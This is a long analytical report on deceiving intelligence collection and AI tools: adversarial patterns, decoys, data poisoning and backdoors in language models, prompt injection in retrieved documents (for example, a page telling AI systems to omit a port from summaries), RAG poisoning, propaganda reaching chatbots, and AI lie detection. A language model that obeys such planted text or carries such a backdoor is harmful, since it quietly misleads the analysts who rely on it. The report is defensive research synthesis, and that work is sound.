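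They also argue that video would expose a moving vehicle. At 30 frames a second, even a pattern that fooled the model in 99% of frames would fail about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for software to track the vehicle. But this assumes errors in different frames are independent, when consecutive frames are nearly identical. A pattern that works from directly overhead might hide the vehicle for a whole pass, then fail completely once the drone moves to one side.

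The argument that attackers would need to know a lot about the model is the weakest part of the case, because RAND's own black-box attack did nearly as well as its white-box one. The argument about scale has held up better, since the simulated decal of 2026 lost most of its effect at about the height where the patterns on the Jeep had failed four years earlier. Neither result rules out patterns working at close range. A drone that uses image recognition to steer itself into a vehicle ends its flight within a few metres of the roof, and RAND's scenario of distant reconnaissance doesn't cover such an attack.

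The conclusion also doesn't cover decoys, because the study considered only attempts to make a system miss something and left attempts to make it detect something that isn't there for later work.

### An odd pattern or a good decoy

An adversarial pattern may fool the software but look strange to a person. A bright, blotchy sheet on a lorry is conspicuous to anyone who sees the photograph, but if the pattern works, the software doesn't flag the lorry and perhaps nobody looks. A decoy, by contrast, is supposed to trigger an alert, which an analyst may then check, so it should look right to both the software and the analyst.

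A deceiver can test a decoy more easily than a pattern designed to fool a recognition model. He can fly his own drone over an inflatable launcher, or over a real one under a net, and ask an officer what she sees. To test a pattern, he needs the enemy's model or a good substitute. Suppose he thinks there is a 25% chance that his substitute is close enough. The pattern works 70% of the time if it is and 5% of the time if it isn't. The overall chance that the pattern works is then about 21%, and he may never find out whether it did.

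Most armies would therefore do better with nets and decoys. Zhang and colleagues argue similarly that a transmitter able to insert false objects into a radar picture could fool people as well as software, so there would be little sense in using it for noise that fools only the software. Patterns are still cheap to print, and an army that expects low-flying drones might add them to vehicles it has already tried to hide. They would be more useful to an attacker who had stolen the model or knew it was a commercial one.

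### What defences achieved

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked examples, usually new ones that the computer generates at every step. The best-known early test, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), used the same collection of tiny pictures as RAND. Under a strong white-box attack that changed each pixel only slightly, accuracy was about 4% for an ordinary model and 46% for an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained model was less accurate on unaltered pictures, at 87% against 95%. A model that resists slight changes to every pixel may also still be fooled by a bold pattern on a roof.

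*ARMOR* (2026) applies robust training to detectors that find cars in aerial images, using little training data. It distinguishes attackers who know nothing about the defence and use a pattern made on another model from attackers who design their pattern with the defence in mind. The first attack is more practical, but the second is a harder test, and a defence tested only against the first may fail once its design leaks.

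Other defences also had drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues tried keeping several models in reserve, so that the defender could replace one if an enemy stole it, but this meant splitting the training data. Under the same black-box attack, each of three models trained on a third of the data was only 10% to 12% accurate, compared with 18% for one model trained on all of it. Scrambling the pixels in a way the attacker couldn't copy made attacks much less effective, but reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

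RAND recommends checking several kinds of sensor against each other, arguing that a printed pattern won't fool radar. RAND didn't test this in the study, and the benefit depends on how the software combines the results. Suppose a camera, a radar and a radio receiver each miss 10% of vehicles, independently. If the software reports a vehicle when at least two of them detect it, it misses 2.8% of vehicles. If a printed pattern then hides every vehicle from the camera, it misses 19%. Accepting a detection from any one sensor would reduce this to 1%, but then a decoy would need to fool only one sensor to be reported as a vehicle.

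Sensors can also fail together without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Two of its three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote wouldn't have helped. The software also discarded its record of her movement each time it reclassified her, which it did at least six times in 5.6 seconds. The researchers recommend that military systems keep tracking an object even when its label changes.

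In 2019, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception programme. Its best-known public products are testing tools, including Armory, software that runs attacks and defences under the same conditions, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patterns in public places. These make it easier to compare defences fairly, but they aren't evidence that any deployed military model can resist deception.

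Zhang and colleagues think an army could distribute a retrained model within hours, but it would learn that it needs one only through luck, spot checks or statistical alerts. Unlike a decoy, a vehicle the software never reported leaves no wreckage to examine.

### What a correct label leaves open

These experiments tested whether a model could find an object, name it or recognise a voice, but not whether it could tell why a vehicle was there. Even a detector that no pattern could fool would not distinguish an attack from a bluff that involved the same vehicles.

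## Experiments on planted text and poisoned training data

Planted text can explain why an object is there, while a decoy only puts the object in view. A government that can't hide its convoys can publish an article saying they are carrying flood relief, and a language model that summarises open sources may repeat the claim. Researchers have tested how easily false text influences a model's output, mostly using models and document collections that they controlled. According to the survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), research on AI tools for open-source intelligence still largely lacks tests against an adversary.

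### Three routes into a language model

Training adjusts a model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. Anything a target posted before the developer collected that text can therefore affect the weights. But the target doesn't control when the developer collects the text, and many months may pass before an analyst uses the finished model.

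When the analyst asks a question, retrieval software searches a collection of documents for the few that best match it and passes them to the model, which uses them to write its answer. This doesn't require changing the model's weights, so a page posted in the morning can affect an answer that afternoon. Corrupting either the training text or the document collection is called data poisoning.

Prompt injection is text hidden in collected material that a language model follows as an instruction. *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes how such instructions can reach a model inside retrieved documents. The model receives the analyst's request and the documents as one text, and may follow instructions from either. For example, a page about a port might contain an instruction for AI systems to leave the port out of their summaries. If the model follows it, the summary contains no false statement for the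 analyst to check. Anyone who read the page's full text would probably spot the instruction, but analysts use summaries to avoid reading every page.

Developers train models to give a user's instructions priority over text from untrusted sources. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which this training helped. But a target can plant instructions on many pages. If a model has a 1 in 200 chance of obeying each page, independently of the others, a target that plants 100 pages has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

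### What 250 documents did

The best-known experiment on poisoned training data comes from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random word fragments.

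The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total. They gave each model the openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and measured how garbled its continuations were. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, but the attack failed with 100.

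Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text, yet they worked as well as they did on the smallest model. The absolute number of poisoned examples also mattered most when the researchers fine-tuned finished models by training them further on a smaller set of examples. In one test, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

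An analyst would notice gibberish, so this backdoor could disrupt a system but couldn't quietly mislead its users. The study didn't attempt to plant a false belief about the world, which may well be harder. 250 articles claiming that a brigade is at half strength would compete with everything else written about that brigade, whereas nothing else in the training text contradicted what the poisoned documents taught about the trigger.

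A backdoor that made a model label messages containing a trigger as routine would be more useful to a target, which could put the trigger in radio traffic it knows the enemy collects. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) examines a related danger, a poisoned model that handles security alerts. The paper describes its work as an early investigation, and the alerts it used were synthetic and all had the same structure.

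Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The study is therefore good evidence that a few hundred poisoned documents can plant a backdoor even when the training set is large, but it doesn't show that anyone could use them to control a finished model.

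### Getting a document retrieved and believed

*ToxicRAG* (2026) formally sets out two conditions for a document planted for retrieval to succeed. The search software must pick the document from the collection, and the model must then adopt its claim. If a planted page has an 80% chance of being picked and, once picked, a 60% chance of having its claim adopted, it succeeds 48% of the time.

If an analyst asks why the 4th Brigade has moved to the border, a planted page devoted to that question will match it better than a long news report that mentions the brigade once. That close match can also make the page easier to detect. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that ordinary documents are usually broader and overlap less with any one question, and proposes filtering out suspicious documents before the model answers. RAGSentinel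 warns that a filter that checks only wording relies on text the attacker controls.

*UniC-RAG* (2025) reports a success rate of over 90% across about 2,000 questions after researchers added 100 planted texts to a collection of millions. Each planted text served about 20 questions on average. Texts that work for many questions would help a target that can guess what analysts ask about but not their exact words. However, the researchers inserted the texts themselves, while a target would first have to get an intelligence service to collect them. The researchers' aims, such as sending users to malicious websites, also differed from changing an assessment of what an army intends.

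*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that poisoned content can persist across questions and sessions, so one planted page that gets through could influence many reports before somebody removes it.

### Fake threat reports and fake secrets

Companies that defend computer networks collect reports on hackers' methods, many from public feeds, and use software to extract details such as addresses to block. In 2021, Priyanka Ranade and colleagues generated fake reports of this kind with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. *AuthRank* (2025) warns that newer systems, in which a model chooses what to read next, may follow one poisoned source to another, and it proposes scoring the credibility of sources. Even if a fake report didn't hide an attack, it could lead a company to cut off a supplier by listing the supplier's server as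 hostile.

Models also make mistakes with genuine threat reports. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tested them on 350 real reports averaging about 3,000 words, far longer than the sentences and short paragraphs in earlier tests. The models performed poorly and gave inconsistent answers when asked again, and their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. A wrong entry in a threat database is therefore weak evidence that someone planted false information.

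*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) tested planted information against an attacker. Researchers planted fake passwords and keys for ARTEX, an AI agent that breaks into computer systems. In 55 of 110 valid runs, the value the researchers extracted from the agent's work was a planted fake. ARTEX never recorded the fake in 18 of those runs, questioned it in 7, and reported it as a genuine finding in the other 30.

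When ARTEX flagged something as suspect, it did so because of a consistency check. In one run it tried a leaked administrator password and, when the login failed, called the password a decoy. It then reported a planted key from the same file as genuine. A human investigator would probably have distrusted the whole file. ARTEX could at least test the password, but an analyst who reads that a brigade is short of fuel usually has no such test.

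### Chatbots and the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites republish material from sources such as Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and produce nothing original. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a French government agency exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024, and the network published over 3.6 million articles that year.

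Few people seem to read these sites. The Decoder reports that one has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suspected that the intended audience was AI. Its researchers call this "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, though they describe the intent only as potential.

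In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten chatbots. It asked them about 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for using obscure ones designed to evade safety filters. They also say it counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

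In April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues ran their own audit, putting 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They used four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim. 8% cited the Pravda network, and most of those warned that the claims were unverified or disputed. Still, about a third of the citations that didn't support a false claim presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports".

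The 416 answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because each chatbot got the same 13 prompts eight times. The chatbots dated from spring 2025, and newer ones could do better or worse. But the 5% figure is a better estimate than NewsGuard's because, unlike that figure, it comes from a published set of prompts and distinguishes repeating a claim from debunking it.

Nearly all the citations appeared in answers to narrow questions that matched Pravda stories and that reputable media hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to data voids, topics on which reliable information is scarce, rather than to successful grooming. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out an attempt at manipulation, because a propagandist can deliberately fill a void. The researchers accept that some voids may be artificial. Lawfare describes how false stories that spread across fringe sites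 can come to dominate such topics.

A low average is also less reassuring for an intelligence analyst than for the public. Many people ask chatbots about events that hundreds of newspapers have covered, but an analyst may ask about one depot in a closed military district, where the only local source is the government she is investigating.

The language of the question may matter too. Those two audits of the Pravda network compared chatbots rather than languages, and Alyukov and colleagues used only English. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested models that anyone can download and found that one adapted for Ukrainian was the least resistant to Russian disinformation when the prompts were in Russian, while one adapted for Russian rejected it most strongly. The choice of training text and the language and form of the prompt mattered more than the country a model was meant for.

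One possible remedy is to remove the network's sites from the training data. TildeOpen's developers excluded them along with others under EU sanctions, but they don't report how much this changed the model's answers. Filtering the training data also wouldn't stop a chatbot from finding the sites through a web search.

### How much forged evidence changes an answer

An analyst's main job is to decide how far to believe a claim given the evidence. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how language models do this, using 4,800 false claims based on real news articles. They had one model draft supporting evidence, such as invented expert statements, then used rounds of criticism and rewriting to remove anything that conflicted with well-known facts. Other models then rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

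For the hardest false claims, which stayed close to the truth but changed its meaning, GPT-5's average belief score was 1.94 without evidence. Unrevised evidence lowered it slightly, to 1.72. One round of revision raised it to 3.57, and three rounds raised it to 3.91. For obvious falsehoods, three rounds raised the score only from 1.19 to 2.86, so the model still leaned towards disbelief. A single piece of revised evidence produced most of the effect.

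Step-by-step reasoning didn't protect the models. After three rounds, the Chinese model Qwen-Turbo gave the hardest claims a score of 4.05 with reasoning on and 3.36 with it off. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models favour a coherent story over what they have learned about the world.

The rise in belief may be reasonable. Human experts also rated the forged evidence fairly credible, at 3.79 out of 5, and someone with no other information should usually believe a claim more after reading credible support for it. But a careful analyst would ask who could have written the evidence and why, especially if it came from a channel the target controls.

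Wan and colleagues tried to prompt that question by having another model describe the intent behind each piece of evidence before the main model read it. GPT-5's score for the hardest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81 when the model that had written the forgeries also wrote these warnings, but only to 3.51 when an unrelated model wrote them. Both scores were still well above the original 1.94. All these scores are for false claims, so they don't show whether the warnings would make a model equally suspicious of true ones.

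Evidence against a claim may have too little effect on language models. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) gave models information that conflicted with the right answer. The study's Bayesian assumptions predicted that both confidence and accuracy would fall, but among the models and methods tested, both fell only for GPT-4o when it was asked to state its confidence in words.

### Whether copies count as confirmation

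A model that counts each copy of a news agency story as separate evidence makes the same mistake as an analyst who treats ten messages from one script as independent. Such copies are common in ordinary news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found near-copies from other outlets for 18.9% of 200,000 sampled English articles, and they consider this a lower bound.

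In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. Most models preferred a government agency's version to a social media user's. But the models switched to the user's version when it appeared twice, even though both copies came from the same user.

A second copy of the text from the same user moved the models' answers by an average of 30 percentage points, nearly as much as the 34 points from a second copy posted by a different user. When both users' names appeared above a single copy, the answers moved by only 6 points. So the models responded much more to seeing the text twice than to the number of people behind it. They had to choose an answer without reasoning step by step, and some might do better if allowed to reason.

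The labels that made government sources more persuasive were also only text. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when nothing confirms the claim. A forger could therefore attribute a planted message to a more persuasive source as well as repeat it.

Metales and colleagues used false claims about invented people, so the models had no knowledge to check the claims against. The table shows the share of claims each model accepted as true.

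| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they have one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14 billion weights) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models clearly treated copies as confirmation, and the note had little effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after one report, so copies could add little. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the increase from one report to three copies could be chance, but the model accepted every claim when the wording varied. A deceiver can vary the wording by asking a language model to rewrite the story.

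Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to the note is less ideal than it looks, because the model apparently treated the note as a warning that the story was false. It also rejected every true claim about invented people that came with the note. It had accepted 64% of the false claims after a single report, so it should have accepted about as many from three copies of one report.

Telling a model to count each source once can also cause errors, because reports from the same source aren't always exact copies. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave newer models six reports from two sources, with each report correct 65% of the time. They told the models how closely reports from the same source depended on each other, and compared the models' answers with the exact probabilities.

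When one source gives three agreeing reports and the starting odds are even, the claim has a 65% chance of being true if the reports are pure copies and an 86% chance if their errors are independent. Following the instruction to count the source once gives 65% in both cases, which is too cautious when the errors are independent. In that case, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, which made their answers worse. The instruction made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when errors were independent but more accurate when the reports were pure copies. An analyst seldom knows how dependent her reports are, so she usually can't tell in advance whether the instruction will help.

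### Removing copies before the model reads them

Schuster and colleagues told models that repetition alone shouldn't influence their choice, but this usually didn't restore the models' original preference for the more credible source. Fine-tuning worked better, and when combined with a prompt about credibility, it reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% in one small model. The researchers don't know whether this result would hold for more realistic documents.

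Metales and colleagues instead removed copies before the model saw them. Their first detector compared wording and caught 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. Their second detector checked whether a later article added names, dates, numbers or quotations, because a rewritten article tends to keep those of the original. It caught 91% of the rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

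They then inserted true and false claims into real news articles and ran both detectors. The next table gives the share of false claims that phi4 accepted when given every report and when given only one from each group of detected copies.

| Source of the false reports | Every report shown | One report per group |
|---|---|---|
| Reprints of one article | 57% | 9% |
| Rewrites by a language model | 67% | 14% |
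| Rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| Separate sources that agreed on a lie | 62% | 61% |

The result for reprints is partly circular, because the researchers had found those reprints with the same wording detector. The results for rewrites don't have this problem. Removing copies lowered the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by only 2.4 percentage points, but that share was about half to begin with. Llama 3.2's share fell by 10 points, because repetition had also led it to accept true claims.

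The second detector flagged only 17% of cases in which journalists had written two articles from the same agency story or press release, because journalists usually add details. A target that briefs several reporters could therefore get its story into articles that the software treats as independent.

Separate sources can agree on a lie without copying each other's text. In 1944, MI5's double agents reported different details of the same imaginary army, so comparing their reports for copied text wouldn't have exposed them.

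## Tests of people and machines at reading intent and spotting deception

In 2005, DARPA's RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making) programme tested whether software could anticipate an enemy in battle as well as experienced soldiers could, and whether it could recognise a feint. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes the programme's first two experiments.

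### Nine feints in a simulated city

Each game was a battle of about two hours in a computer simulation of a square kilometre of city. The friendly side, Blue, had 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles, and might have to protect four buildings or rescue an aircrew. Five experienced wargamers controlled the enemy, Red, which had 20 small teams of insurgents.

In some games, software gave the Blue commander predictions of what Red would do in the next 30 minutes. In the others, two intelligence experts and two operations experts gave him the predictions. The same commander played each scenario both ways, several days apart and not always in the same order. Nobody told the Red players whether Blue was using the software or the experts, and interviews afterwards confirmed that they couldn't tell.

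Both sides could see the position, strength and movement of every unit. Red couldn't hide an ambush, so it could deceive Blue only by moving visible troops in a way that suggested the wrong purpose. Red attempted nine such feints, of which the software identified four and the human staff three.

That difference is not statistically significant. If the software caught a third of feints on average, it would still catch four or more out of nine about 35% of the time. Four out of nine is compatible with a true detection rate from about 14% to 79%. Ownby and Kott also don't report the number of false alarms, and a program that labeled every advance a feint would have caught all nine. But both the software and the staff missed more than half the feints despite having perfect information about the enemy's location, which fits the idea that better sensors don't reveal intent.

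The staff's predictions of where Red's teams would go were, on average, off by twice the distance of the software's. In some games the software placed 19 of the 20 teams within one building of their true position.

The software was also quicker to recognise mood. When the organisers told Red to play certain teams as demoralised, it generally identified the same teams as the staff did, but 10 to 15 minutes sooner. In one game it labelled a team beside Blue's advance as cowardly. Blue's commander didn't reinforce that flank, and the team never attacked. An enemy who knew how the software recognised cowardice could have told a brave team to hang back.

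Blue scored higher with the software in 11 of 18 pairs of games. If the software and the staff were equally good, Blue would do at least that well with the software about 24% of the time. In the second experiment, the average scores were 75.5 with the software and 72.3 with the staff. Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance of that result at 81%, below the 95% that researchers usually require. The commanders had to follow the software's general recommendations for their own troops, so the scores partly measure its tactical advice.

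The first phase of RAID had no hidden forces, so it didn't test whether the software could find them. For the next phase, DARPA planned to cut what each side initially knew about the other's forces to about 25%.

### Deceptive paths

Goal recognition is inferring someone's destination or aim from part of their behaviour. Suppose a lorry enters a town with a square grid of streets, heading for one of two depots. One depot is six blocks north and three west, and the other is six blocks north and three east, so the shortest route to either is nine blocks.

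After each block, an observer calculates how much of a detour the lorry would have made if it were going to each depot:

detour = blocks driven so far + shortest distance still to go − 9

She then gives each depot a weight of e^(−detour), which assumes that drivers usually avoid long detours, and rescales the weights to add up to 100%. If the lorry first moves one block east, the detour is 0 for the eastern depot and 2 for the western one. The weights are 1 and 0.135, so she puts the chance of the eastern depot at 88%.

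A driver who wants to hide that he is going east can do much better:

| Route to the eastern depot | Length in blocks | Estimated chance of east after 1 block | After 6 blocks | With 2 blocks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 east, 6 north | 9 | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 6 north, 3 east | 9 | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 1 west, 6 north, 4 east | 11 | 12% | 12% | 88% |

The second route keeps both depots equally likely as the destination for two-thirds of the journey and adds no distance. The third makes the observer believe the wrong depot is the destination, but adds two blocks.

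*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) presents methods for finding such routes. The methods look for the last point at which the true goal isn't yet the most likely one, which here is the junction three blocks west of the eastern depot. The blocks already driven add equally to both detours and cancel out, so the estimate depends only on where the lorry is now. So although the third route deceives the observer more strongly than the second, it can't bring the lorry any closer to the depot before she realises where it is going.

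On open ground, hiding the destination would add more distance. A vehicle that drove due north and then turned east would travel about a third farther than one that went diagonally.

Masters and Sardina's observer was a program that assumed routes would be efficient. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) also tested people, who identified a simulated agent's true goal less reliably when the agent hid it than when the agent behaved honestly.

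An observer who expects deception can learn something else from the second route. There are 84 shortest routes to each depot, and only one of them goes six blocks north before turning. If honest drivers chose among these routes at random, they would take that one about 1% of the time. Suppose the observer thinks 5% of drivers are hiding their destination and that all of them drive this way. After six blocks north, she should be about 82% sure that this driver is hiding something, but the two depots are still equally likely. (Real drivers often stay on one road because it is simpler, so she should be less sure than this.)

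### Making the target reveal itself

The observer in this example can only watch, but she might learn more by changing the target's situation. *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent* (Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar, 2020) tests this on a honeypot, a computer that defenders set up for intruders to attack. The defender tries to find out whether the intruder wants to steal private data, alter data that a business depends on, or establish a permanent presence on the machine.

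An intruder's early steps reveal little, because in the computer's logs a search for security holes can look much like a search for files. The defender's software therefore estimates both what kind of intruder it is facing and what that intruder believes about the machine, such as whether it contains real data. After each step, it updates both estimates and chooses its next deception.

For example, the software might first mislead the intruder about its access rights, which makes the intruder more likely to look around. When the intruder's searches suggest what it is after, the software plants a fake file of that kind and checks whether the intruder takes it.

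Shinde and colleagues compared this adaptive defender with one that only watched and one that put out every decoy at the start. In 30 simulated trials, intruders stayed for an average of 5.9 steps with the adaptive defender, 4.3 with the passive one and 3.3 when all the decoys were in place. The adaptive defender often became certain of the intruder's true aim within six steps. Putting out every decoy worked badly because intruders found two kinds of valuable data on a machine that should have had only one, suspected a trap and left.

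Probing can reveal intent better than watching because the observer can choose a situation in which different intentions lead to different behaviour. The false radio call at Pokrovsk was a probe of this kind. Suppose an intruder is equally likely to be a thief or a saboteur. If the intruder is a thief, the logs show what looks like a search of personal folders with probability 0.55; if a saboteur, with probability 0.45. Four such entries, treated as independent, raise the chance of a thief from 50% to only 69%. But if the observer plants a fake payroll file that a thief would copy with probability 0.8 and a saboteur with probability 0.05, one copy of the file raises the chance from 50% to 94%.

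A probe is much less useful if the target recognises it. If a saboteur who suspected a trap copied the payroll file with probability 0.6 to look like a thief, seeing the file copied would raise the chance that the intruder was a thief to only 57%. The simulated intruders never tried this kind of deception. They followed plans that the researchers had calculated for each type, and the defender's software knew all three types in advance. When the intruders believed there was even a 10% chance of decoys, they often left quickly.

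The researchers also tried the method on a real computer with scripted attacks. The adaptive defender again kept the intruder engaged for longer and became almost certain of the intruder's aim, falling short of full certainty because the real logs were harder to interpret. The test is good evidence that the method can run on a real machine, but weaker evidence that it would work on a skilled human, whose aim might not be on the list.

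### AI as a judge of honesty

Intelligence services also have to judge what people tell them, and people are bad at distinguishing truth from lies. In 2006, Bond and DePaulo combined results from more than 200 research reports and found an average accuracy of 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. People correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tend to believe what they hear.

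Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, tested whether AI detects lies better than people do. In 12 experiments, AI judges given different personas assessed recordings of human speakers. In the most striking result, the judges correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. They called most speakers liars, and would be right about 53% of the time if half the speakers were lying.

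A verdict of "lie" from such a judge is very weak evidence of lying. The judge says "lie" about 85.8% of liars and 80.5% of truthful speakers, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.07. If an agency thinks there is a 10% chance that a source is lying, this verdict should raise its estimate to only about 10.6%.

The AI judges' bias also changed with the setting, as they tended to suspect people under short interrogation but to believe people talking about their friends. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) reports that eight language models were biased towards belief across 4,800 judgements. Models that reasoned before answering were less trusting than the others, but still more trusting than people. Newer models may be more accurate, but these results give an agency little reason to assume that a model's bias in one setting will carry over to another.

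Software trained to detect lies can do well on material like its training examples. Loconte and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, trained a model on true and false written statements about opinions, memories and plans. It did much better than chance on the kinds of statement included in its training, but little better than chance on a kind it hadn't seen.

Trained deceivers are even harder to detect. Volunteers in lie-detection studies usually have little time to prepare and little to lose if nobody believes them. A double agent may rehearse his story for months with people who know which details the other side can check. If he can get the detection software the other side uses, he can also practise until it rates his story as true. Double agents also tell the truth much of the time, as MI5's did in 1944, so even someone who could judge every statement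 perfectly would correctly clear most of their reports.

Lie detection can also fail when the speaker is sincere. Even a perfect lie detector would have cleared the many members of Hamas who didn't know about the planned attack on Israel.

### The NATO deepfake exercise

Planners at a NATO exercise in late 2025 reportedly trusted a fabricated news video over accurate intelligence reports. The account comes from *Reality Defender Joins NATO’s Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*, by Rauschenbach, Reality Defender's head of public sector business. The company made the fakes for the exercise and sells software for detecting deepfakes (realistic media made or altered with AI).

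The participants were experienced planners at the operational level, between overall strategy and individual battles. They received detailed, verified reports that there was no imminent threat, mixed with false analysis and deepfakes. According to Rauschenbach, they repeatedly ignored the accurate reports and ordered military action in a fictional region because of a single video. She blames the combination of deepfakes and time pressure.

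Her account doesn't give the number of planners or how many believed the video. It also doesn't mention a comparison group that saw the same reports without the video, so some planners might have ordered action even without it. People in a military exercise may reasonably expect a crisis and could see a report that nothing is happening as background to the real problem.

It is unclear whether anyone had warned the planners about fakes. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* describes their task as telling good AI from bad, which would mean they knew. Rauschenbach's post says only that they faced both. The article retells the post and adds no independent evidence about the results.

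NATO's own accounts do little to confirm the story. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *GLOW 2025* (2025) mentions a September 2025 experiment on the "Cognitive Impact of Artificial Intelligence", with three companies from France, Britain and the United States and eight supporting experts. It examined how AI influences operators' and commanders' decisions. This may well be the same exercise, but NATO doesn't name the companies, mention deepfakes or give any results.

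The programme ended in Istanbul that October. Neither NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO’s Innovation Continuum 2025 Culminates in SHINE Event* (2025) nor the NATO Communications and Information Agency's *Innovation Continuum 2025 successfully wraps up in Türkiye* (2025) mentions the deepfake test. Both are short news items about a large event, so the omission isn't evidence that the test went differently.

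The exercise probably happened, and a convincing video plausibly misled some of the planners. But the company's evidence is not enough to support its conclusion that armies urgently need automatic deepfake detection. The company reports no comparison between planners with and without a detector, or between deepfakes and an ordinary false report.

### What the designs have in common

| Test | Did the observer know that deception was possible? | Did the organisers know the truth? | Could the target adapt its deception? |
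|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | Yes, looking for feints was part of the task | Yes, Red knew which moves were feints | Yes, within each game |
| Deceptive paths | The program assumed honest, efficient routes | Yes, the planner set the goal | No, the route was planned beforehand |
| Honeypot | The defender was the one using deception | Yes, each intruder had a fixed aim | No, intruders could leave but not fake an aim |
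| AI judges of honesty | Yes, they had to say who was lying | Yes | No, the statements were already recorded |
| NATO exercise | Unclear | Yes, the scenario was fictional | The published account doesn't mention it |

To check an observer's answers, a test's organisers must know the truth, but they don't have to fix the target's behaviour in advance. RAID's organisers let human players improvise and asked them which moves were feints. They also told the observers to look for feints, so the results may overstate how well analysts would spot feints they weren't expecting.

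A better version of RAID would choose at random whether Red had to feint or attack in earnest, and count false alarms as well as misses. It would also tell the Red players, before their next game, which feints had worked. The main obstacle is the number of games this would take. RAID had nine feints, but the organisers would need about 300 against the staff and another 300 against the software to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true detection rate of 33% from one of 44% at the usual standard of significance.

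## Countermeasures, and the consequences when they fail

Researchers have tested defences for image classifiers and language models in the laboratory, with mixed results. Most other countermeasures change how an intelligence service collects and checks information. Experts often recommend these, but few controlled trials have tested them, so most of the evidence comes from history and single cases.

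### Tracing where data came from

Provenance is the record of where data came from and who handled it. A camera can build this record into a photograph by calculating a short code from the file and signing the code with a secret key. If anyone later changes even one pixel, the code no longer matches, and software can detect this using the camera's public key. Anyone who edits the file openly can add a signed entry to the record.

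Engineers have thoroughly tested digital signatures, which are good at exposing altered files. But a signed photograph can show an inflatable decoy launcher, and a target can sign its own false messages. An analyst can use a signature to identify a source, but she still has to decide whether to believe that source.

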